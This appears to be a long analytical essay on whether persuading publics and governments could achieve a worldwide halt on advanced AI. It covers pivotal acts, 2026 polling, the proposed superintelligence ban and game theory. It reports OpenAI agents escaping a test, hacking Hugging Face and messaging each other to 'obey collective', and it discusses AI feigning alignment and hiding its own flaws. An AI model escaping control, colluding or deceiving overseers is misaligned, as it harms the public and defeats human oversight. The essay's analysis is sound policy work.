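Some people hope that a near-disaster will convince governments where arguments have failed. Alignment researchers discussed a proposal to release a rogue AI that would almost take over the world, so that the shock would make everyone stop. A critic replied that governments that saw this happen would probably try to develop AGI themselves. They might do so even if they understood the risk, because each could believe that the others were rushing and that it would do a better job. The critic put the proposal's chance of success below 50 per cent, and probably below 10.

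The critic also suggested that the proposal had seemed plausible because its author had probably imagined being in charge of China, asked what he would do after such a scare, and taken the answer as a prediction of what China would do. Anyone planning a persuasion campaign can make the same mistake, because campaigners already believe that a careful developer would fail too. A government won't learn this from an accident alone. Investigators usually find that someone was careless, and a government that reads their report may decide to put more careful people in charge. The percentages are guesses, but the objection shows that a campaign has to convince people that even careful developers would fail, as well as frighten them.

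### Could people already do it?

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the claim that people could already do anything that a harmlessly weak AI could help them do. This treats what people can do without AI as fixed, but a task within their power may still take ten years of work. In June 2022, before MIRI turned to policy, hardly anyone had begun working toward a worldwide halt, so the failure to win one by then was weak evidence that nobody could. If people can bring about a halt without AI, Yudkowsky is still right that no weak pivotal act exists, since the definition requires an AI, but his conclusion no longer gives any reason to despair.

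H could also rise as the evidence improves. Christiano lists several ways aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period without any single system performing a pivotal act. They could advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the risk from unaligned AI, and use up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. An AI could demonstrate the risk without being a gifted speaker. For example, an experiment showing that a certain kind of training reliably produces a deceptive system could be persuasive because other laboratories can repeat it.

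The critic of the staged takeover saw some promise in the related idea of having an AI look for all the ways alignment could go wrong. Errors would matter less in this task than in most others. Even if half the dangers the AI listed were imaginary, the other half might still make people stop, whereas one wrong assurance that a system is safe could kill everyone. It also seems easier to check that a described failure is real than to check that nothing can fail. But an AI able to do this well might itself be dangerous, its findings might help developers build more capable systems, and it could mislead people by leaving out problems that applied to itself.

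Yudkowsky expects early evidence to understate the danger, because many problems will appear only once an AI is intelligent enough to be lethal. If a system learns to look more aligned than it is, researchers may not see the later problems at all. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. But he agrees that there will probably be no strong consensus until existing systems pose a significant annual risk of catastrophe. On this view, better evidence makes the case for stopping more convincing only as the time left to act on it runs out.

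Persuasion can lower R as well. Yudkowsky's estimate of the power required assumes that the other developers do not want to stop, which is what persuasion tries to change. The estimate also leaves out potential allies such as governments. Facebook AI Research could ignore a clever argument on Twitter, but it could not easily ignore American law, and a government that decides to stop AI development can use its police, customs officers and army to do it. A persuasive AI or a human campaigner would not need to have that power. *AGI Ruin* therefore makes a strong case against campaigns that only improve public opinion. Its argument about weak systems is much less effective against a campaign that wins over the governments with jurisdiction over nearly all advanced chips, although the remaining developers could still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

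Christiano does not think such a campaign would be easy, and a policy change of this size would be historically unusual. But he thinks it is still much more likely than human survival is by Yudkowsky's estimate. A person would need to be extremely confident that ordinary political influence will fail before preferring to build a powerful AI and use it to impose the policy. Christiano thinks someone who knew far more about government than he does might be entitled to that confidence, but Yudkowsky does not seem to him to be that person.

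### A pivotal act needs politics too

Destroying every GPU would stop AI development only until manufacturers made more. A reader of *AGI Ruin* pointed this out in 2022, and predicted that people would regard the act as extreme terrorism, the authorities would jail the team, everyone else would rebuild the chips, and AI safety would become a taboo subject. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something larger. The intervention would have to burn all GPUs in clusters of more than four and prevent anyone from making new clusters. It would also have to withstand "the reaction of existing political entities" and the many interest groups that would try to shut the team down. He thought an act on that scale would save the world for an extended period.

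R is considerably larger if the political reaction counts as part of the task. One defender of pivotal acts gave the example of Iceland melting the world's GPUs. To succeed, Iceland would then have to stop other countries from bombing its AGI project's servers or kidnapping its researchers, and keep destroying new chips until humanity had worked out what to do next. Chip designers could also fight back, perhaps by disguising AI chips as ordinary processors or by training models on ordinary processors.

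The team might not get that far unnoticed. The commenter who had discussed monitoring pointed out that thinking of a design is a tiny part of most engineering work. To make anything like a swarm of microscopic machines, the team would have to order parts months ahead, build a factory, spend billions of dollars and repeat the process after each failure, while its technicians talked in bars and competitors tried to hire them. The commenter also cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably including two governments, knew exactly which equipment they wanted to break, but by the best estimate destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. A superintelligence might need fewer attempts than human engineers, but it would still depend on suppliers and builders at first.

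Another participant asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team, since otherwise the nearest authority would presumably seize the AGI. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not see a realistic way for anyone to get into this position, even with the alignment problem solved. He also saw a "sociological problem", because nobody in charge of a government would understand why the act was necessary. This looked much less impossible to him than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it. The closest he came to a scenario was an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. The participant doubted that Singapore could keep an AGI that larger countries wanted. A worse possibility was that researchers would solve alignment and then find that nobody had worked on the politics.

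A pivotal act therefore needs persuasion too, unless the team has enough power to act without it. Its political advantage is that the team might have to convince only one government. But that government would have to approve the destruction of valuable property in every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, which is far more extreme than agreeing to a treaty. Christiano adds that a laboratory able to enforce a ban on chips could also dictate any other terms, so existing states would correctly see the project as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

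Some defenders would avoid governments altogether. One suggested using AGI to move the team to the Moon before it melted the GPUs, and thought the rest of the world might plausibly give in for about ten years after such a display of force. This plan needs less political support but a much more capable AI, which brings back the danger that made people look for weak pivotal acts. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act". The term leaves open what form the defence takes and who runs it, but makes clear that an aligned AI would have to be capable enough to provide it.

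### Yudkowsky's own campaign for a ban

Yudkowsky now appears to recommend what he earlier called impossible. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI'." Less than a year later, he called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he argues that only state-backed law, applied everywhere, can solve the problem.

In the 2022 passage, however, Yudkowsky allowed that joint restraint could lift the deadline if progress in both hardware and software halted completely everywhere on Earth. A worldwide ban attempts to meet that condition, at least for hardware. He remains as hostile to partial measures as before. He argues that data centres legal only in Iceland could still produce the superintelligence that kills everyone, and that if Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the company would replace him. In his view, shutting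 down 5 per cent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5 per cent of people. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 on Twitter would still not save anyone.

He is more hopeful about what governments can do than he was in 2022, when he saw no "grownups" in charge who would understand the need for a pivotal act. In 2026 he cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent showing that a ban "can be done; not easily, not trivially". He also says he was asked about a proposed American ban on new data centres until there were sensible regulations, and replied that a superintelligence could kill people as easily from a data centre in another country. The proposal later gained a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words had plausibly had any effect.

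Yudkowsky concludes from this that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than he once believed. But he is comparing them with the picture he got from "angry libertarian literature" decades ago, so the remark does not show that he changed his mind after 2022, and he does not retract what he wrote that year. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum thread about the *TIME* article, thought things were already going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month before. That is a reader's impression, and the American law and national security publication *Lawfare* describes his pessimism as stable since 2022 in a review of his 2025 book.

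It seems most likely that Yudkowsky's ranking of the options changed more than his opinion of any government. MIRI's turn to policy fits this reading, since MIRI had little hope that it would succeed. Yudkowsky can see a treaty as the least hopeless plan without thinking it promising. He told the *New York Times* that anything short of a global shutdown is a "sad little consolation prize" on the way to death, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*.

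Unlike Critch in 2022, he explains how his plan would work, with international supervision of the specialised chips and, if diplomacy fails, conventional strikes on any data centre that escapes it. He denies that this needs a worldwide tyranny, and recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. This seems to conflict with the "world global dictatorship" of his reply to Critch, but Critch's system would have to recognise a rogue AI on any computer, while the treaty's inspectors would look for large collections of unusual and expensive chips.

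Such a treaty would be as forceful as many pivotal acts, but the force would come from armies instead of an AI. Persuasion would therefore have to achieve a great deal. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to be able to say truthfully that their terror of superintelligence outweighs their reluctance to use military force to stop it, even against a nuclear-armed country. He notes that surveys seem to show most people already consider superintelligence a terrible idea. But a person can hold that opinion without wanting to risk a war over it.

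## How far publics and governments are already persuaded

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and in September 2026 two members of Congress proposed a law against building superintelligence. If lack of support is the main obstacle to a halt, it matters how much support already exists.

### What Americans think of AI

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. Blue Rose Research (2026), a political polling firm, asked 6,594 people a similar question online in March, and 57 per cent said AI was moving too fast. Only 41 per cent of the sample were pessimistic about AI's future, so at least 16 per cent thought AI was moving too fast but were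 not pessimistic about its future.

Support for regulation is wider still. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited online panel in June and July, in which 68 per cent thought the government had done too little. Because the two polls used different methods and neither university campaigns on AI, their similar results are strong evidence that roughly seven in ten Americans want more regulation.

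Annenberg had questioned most of the same people in the spring. In about four months, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, but people did not become measurably more pessimistic about AI. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When Quinnipiac offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The list did not include fear of superintelligence, but a company can address all three complaints by building somewhere else.

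None of these questions mentioned extinction. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, 37 per cent of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. That is a large share for such an extreme outcome, but concern that this could happen is much weaker than MIRI's belief that it will happen unless everyone stops.

### How the wording changes the answer

The best-known figures on stopping AI come from organisations that take a side. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5 per cent wanted developers to go as fast as possible.

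Respondents first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". Some explanation is reasonable, since people can't have an opinion about something they have never heard of, but it also makes them think about a danger they may not have had in mind. The condition "until proven safe" probably raises support more than the descriptions do, because anyone who opposes such a pause has to favour going ahead without proof. The question leaves out who would judge the proof, how many years it might take, what the pause would cost, and whether China would pause too.

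Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026 about the bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, and 63 per cent of Republicans supported it. Common Dreams did not print the question. The poll came out two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so respondents could judge only a description of it.

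*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours mandatory safeguards, found that support for a ban depended on the alternative. On 10 and 11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's beat having no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but a ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 21 per cent to 66. Support for a ban on local data centres, described identically in two pairings, was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules and 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards.

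An advocate of a ban could honestly publish the first result in each pair and an opponent the second, but the AI Policy Institute published both. According to its notes on method, it also presented most options with the strongest objection to them, which is more than many sponsors do. An earlier YouGov poll for the institute led to the PC Gamer headline *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The gap between that figure and the 21 per cent of 2026 doesn't show that support for a ban collapsed, because the two polls asked different questions.

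The standards in the 2026 poll were supposed to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Voters could therefore have the protection a ban is meant to provide without giving anything up. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument would think no such standards exist. Most of the 66 per cent have presumably either never heard this argument or don't believe it, and a campaign would have to reach them.

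On an agree-or-disagree question, 82 per cent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled, which is much closer to MIRI's position. If nobody can show this, the statement amounts to support for an indefinite halt. However, agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate support, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. Most people have not yet had to decide what they think about a halt, so there is no true level of support between 21 and 82 per cent for a poll to find.

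Which generation is more worried about AI also depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned about AI than excited, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Annenberg found that younger adults were more pessimistic, with 47 per cent of those under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

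Researchers at the University of Maryland used a more demanding method in a poll on lethal autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. Respondents first judged arguments for and against a treaty banning these weapons. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could give America's enemies an advantage, while 74 to 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. Afterwards, 74 per cent still wanted the United States to work for a treaty and an international agency to enforce it. Campaigners against superintelligence would learn more from a poll like this than from another one in which respondents hear only that a pause would make them safer.

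### Support for staying ahead of China

Many people who want AI to slow down also want their own country to lead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important. If opinion on speed had not changed much since February, at least four in ten Americans thought both that AI was advancing too quickly and that American leadership was at least somewhat important.

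The two views are compatible, since people may support slowing down only if everyone does, but prefer to be in front if nobody does. The poll does not settle whether support is conditional in this way, because Pew did not ask people what they would give up for either aim. An earlier poll that TIME reported did set the two aims against each other, and a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without regulation at home. But rules for American companies are much easier to accept than a complete stop while China continues.

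In Pew's June survey, 36 per cent of respondents thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. That impression may make the public easy to frighten with the prospect of falling further behind. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to care about US leadership in AI (54 per cent to 34), and graduates were more likely to care than people without a degree (50 per cent to 39).

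### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that does not change anyone's vote. In a July 2026 poll of 1,100 likely voters, 28 per cent named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 per cent the economy, 16 per cent immigration and 13 per cent health care (Emerson College Polling, *Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026). At most 16 per cent named any other issue, including AI.

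Polls from the congressional elections of November 2026 gave similar results. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy. In CNN's exit poll, as reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39 per cent chose the economy, 32 democracy, 14 immigration, 8 health care, 4 foreign policy and 3 crime. These figures add up to 100, so CNN apparently did not offer AI as an answer. The poll therefore does not measure how many voters would have chosen AI, although CNN's editors presumably did not expect many.

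When voters can name several concerns, many include AI, or at least its data centres. In the exit poll behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more to them. The think tank Third Way surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, concluded from the results that beneath a general unease, people worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. For most people, such risks include a higher electricity bill but not the end of the world.

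### Opinion in other countries

A worldwide halt needs support outside the United States, but Americans are unusually worried. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a share matched only in Italy. The median across the countries was 34 per cent, and the share in South Korea was 16 per cent.

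Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. In its results, reprinted in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. These figures probably exaggerate Chinese enthusiasm, because Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the population, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Someone could also like AI shopping and translation software and still want a ban on superintelligence. Even so, a campaigner in China would face a public much friendlier to AI than America's, and would have to persuade a small number of officials who do not face competitive elections.

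In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 per cent supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. This figure is similar to the American ones and has the same weakness, because a campaign group commissioned the question.

Governments that have acted on AI have mostly regulated it without stopping it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, but the law does not forbid training such a model.

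### How politicians responded to the Hugging Face breach

MIRI had hoped that a near miss might suddenly create the political will for a halt. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody died, but the public learned that a leading company had lost control of its own systems and had taken nearly two weeks to find out.

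Within days of the disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In September, ten House members from both parties cited the escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up such bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

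These bills would make developers more careful but leave them free to build more capable AI. This partly confirms the warning that governments may blame an accident on carelessness. It does not confirm the more pessimistic prediction that a frightened government would rush to build its own AGI, though the evidence comes only from Congress, and the shock was fairly mild compared with the near-disasters some researchers had in mind.

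The effect on voters is harder to measure. Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, before most people could have heard of OpenAI's part in the attack. In November, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 55 per cent, but it surveyed all adults, not just voters, and asked about AI's effect on their daily lives rather than on society. Some of the rise may be real, and the breach and the arguments over data centres may have contributed to it.

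### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, drew a more radical conclusion from the breach. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they cited messages the escaped agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective".

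The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar said the bill would also outlaw "AI building AI", but promised that nobody would take away people's ChatGPT.

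Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from 3 September, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same day, and its president said it might qualify as AGI, so a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was already illegal under that definition. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, a system had to exceed humans across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any AI able to disempower humanity. Such drafting problems would matter a great deal to a court, though they hardly matter to poll respondents.

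Even if the bill became law, it would fall short of a halt, because the pause would end once the department had its rules in place, and the permanent ban would bind only people subject to American law until other countries agreed to join. For now, the bill matters mostly as a proposal. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Likely Democratic candidates for president had also avoided taking a position on Sanders's call for a pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

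In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on data centres, and most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for pauses in their own states. Support for the ban on superintelligence might grow in the same way, though data centres are visible to local voters in a way that superintelligence isn't.

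### President Trump and the White House Accord

Donald Trump has not been persuaded, and any federal law needs his signature unless two-thirds of both houses override his veto. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

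He may not have meant superintelligence in the usual sense. In the same speech he announced that official documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from Common Dreams, which is unsympathetic to him, reports that he seemed unaware that the term already had a meaning. This gives some support to those who think persuasion is the bottleneck, since a president who does not know what the term means has hardly considered the case against building it. However, he also compared AI favourably with the Industrial Revolution, and learning what the term means would not be enough to change the mind of someone who expects that much growth.

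A week later Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might catch some careless mistakes, but the measures would not stop a company from training a more capable model. Trump had moved a little from his statement about guardrails, to supporting a promise by the companies to police themselves.

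### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centres helped decide key races. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centres central to their campaigns and defeated Republican incumbents. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote two of the most sweeping state laws on AI.

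Two groups with AI industry money backed candidates on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Public First, which takes funding from Anthropic and wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, spent at least $54 million in favour of light regulation. 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, but many of them were in safe seats, so the two success rates are weak evidence of which side voters preferred. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a primary there in June after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

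White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the spending of crypto and AI groups together and found that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. However, one crypto group accounted for $166 million of the industries' spending, and many of the losers were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. CBS News (2026) read the election as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the cost of living. The evidence fits the more modest conclusion that opposing the AI industry did not hurt candidates and probably helped some.

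*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Most winners had promised regulation. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech, which few politicians would have done five years earlier, but he did so while complaining about technology billionaires who build bunkers.

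The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority could give it a hearing. The bill would normally need 60 of 100 votes to pass the Senate, as the spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. A treaty like the one MIRI has drafted would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

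### When majorities get what they want

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure how often American policy follows public opinion. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income), and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

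Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income Americans predicted policy reasonably well on their own, but had almost no influence once the affluent and interest groups were taken into account. They concluded that ordinary citizens get what they want mostly when richer people or organised groups want it too. They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. Even when about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

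Critics mainly dispute the first conclusion. The preferences of the middle and the affluent are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate statistically. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Omar Bashir, 2015) pointed out that the original model explains less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes. If the critics are right, ordinary voters have more power than Gilens and Page thought, but popular proposals still often fail.

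This is more encouraging for regulation than for a halt. Support for a halt reaches 80 per cent only when the question is worded most favourably. If affluent people do have more influence, Pew's finding that graduates care more about American leadership in AI is another obstacle. But the AI industry's money is divided, and a campaign with rich allies is in a better position than one with only public support.

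How strongly people care also affects whether public opinion becomes policy. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states and found that policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time, but more often on issues that attracted attention. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported extending background checks for gun buyers, but the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed. By contrast, residents felt strongly about data centres and the decision was local, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. A worldwide halt would be as difficult to pass as gun legislation, and would also require persuading other countries' legislatures.

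### Whether AI could do the rest of the persuading

If people are already uneasy but not convinced, better persuaders might convince them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This casts doubt on Yudkowsky's assumption that people could already do whatever an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, at least when it comes to persuading ordinary people.

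*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and another group of colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, largely because it persuaded people by packing its answers with factual claims. Somewhat more than a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. A campaign against superintelligence could gain support this way but lose it as soon as a hostile expert checked the claims. Its opponents could also use the same models to argue for building faster.

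No experimenter has tried to persuade a head of government. The participants in these studies were volunteers who risked little by changing their minds and had nobody to consult. A president who began to waver after a conversation with an AI would then talk to economic advisers, generals, party donors and the intelligence services, and some of them would ask what China was going to do.

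## Whether convinced leaders would still race

A president who asks what China will do is assuming that the best choice depends partly on China's. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, describes two situations in which both sides may race, so they can look the same from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so even leaders who trusted each other would race. In an assurance problem, leaders race only because they don't trust each other to stop.

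### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance problem

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Testifying helps a suspect whether or not the other one talks, so both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Each would have a reason to testify even if they had sworn beforehand to say nothing.

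The usual story for the assurance problem comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to stay should stay too, since half a stag is worth more than a hare. If he expects the other to leave, he should hunt a hare. Both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither hunter gains by changing only his own behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both suspects testify.

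People who think a halt is impossible usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a moratorium between states make the same argument, that each state would gain by breaking it even if both knew that a race could end in catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on how likely the leaders think the catastrophe is and how much they value winning.

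### A worked example

Suppose that two states each choose once between halting and racing. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. If both halt, each scores 0. If either races, a catastrophe that costs both states 100 follows with probability p. If the catastrophe does not happen, a state that raced alone gains 10 and the state it left behind loses 10, while two racers finish level and score 0 each. A state's expected score is then:

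| | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival halts | 4.5 | −12 | −45 |
| It halts, the rival races | −14.5 | −28 | −55 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 | −50 |

At 5 per cent the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival halts, a state scores 4.5 by racing and 0 by halting, and if its rival races, it scores −5 by racing and −14.5 by halting. Both therefore race and score −5 each, although they would each have scored 0 if both had halted.

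A lone racer's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is negative once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that level, a state does best to halt if its rival halts, but it still does best to race if its rival races, because dropping out would leave it exposed to the catastrophe and also lose it the contest. A campaign that persuaded both leaders that the risk was 20 per cent rather than 5 would therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem.

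How much trust a leader then needs follows from the table. At 20 per cent, halting is 12 points better than racing if the rival halts and 8 points worse if the rival races. If q is the chance that the rival halts, halting is worthwhile when 12q is at least 8(1 − q), which means when q is at least 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, halting gains 45 points if the rival halts and loses only 5 if it does not, so a leader needs to be just 10 per cent sure. In general the leader must be at least this sure:

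q = (1 − p) / 10p

To hold back from racing, a leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent must be 90 per cent sure that the rival will hold back too, while one who puts it at 99 per cent need be only 0.1 per cent sure. The self-interest argument that Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares make is therefore correct for leaders who are nearly certain of the risk. Leaders who are persuaded but less certain need to trust the rival less than they did before, but they still need some trust.

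Whether leaders race depends on how they value the outcomes as well as on their estimate of the risk. A leader who thought extinction a hundred times as bad as winning was good, instead of ten times, would count a catastrophe as −1,000. At a risk of 5 per cent, that leader should halt if at least 19 per cent sure that the rival will halt. A smaller prize also favours halting. If the lone racer gained only 5 and the other state lost only 5, halting would become the best reply to a halting rival at a risk of just under 5 per cent instead of 9. A campaign could therefore make progress with a leader who doubts the danger by arguing that victory would be worth less than the leader imagines.

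A leader should halt even without trusting the rival if a second racer would add enough risk. So far the risk has been the same whether one state races or two, but two racers might cut more corners than one. If a lone racer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a state that halts while its rival races expects −28. If joining the race raised the risk to 30 per cent, the state would expect −30 by racing. Whenever a second racer raises the risk from 20 per cent to above 28 per cent, halting is better whatever the rival does.

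Many leaders would assume that their own careful scientists reduce the risk by taking part. For the exception to apply, a campaign has to convince them that their own project would add to the danger.

### When only one side is convinced

Suppose that one leader puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other still puts it at 5. The unconvinced leader races whatever happens. Knowing this, the convinced leader expects −20 from racing and −28 from stopping, and so races as well. Persuading only one government therefore changes nothing, unless that government also believes that its own participation would push the risk above 28 per cent. In that case it stops, but everyone still faces the risk from the government that continues.

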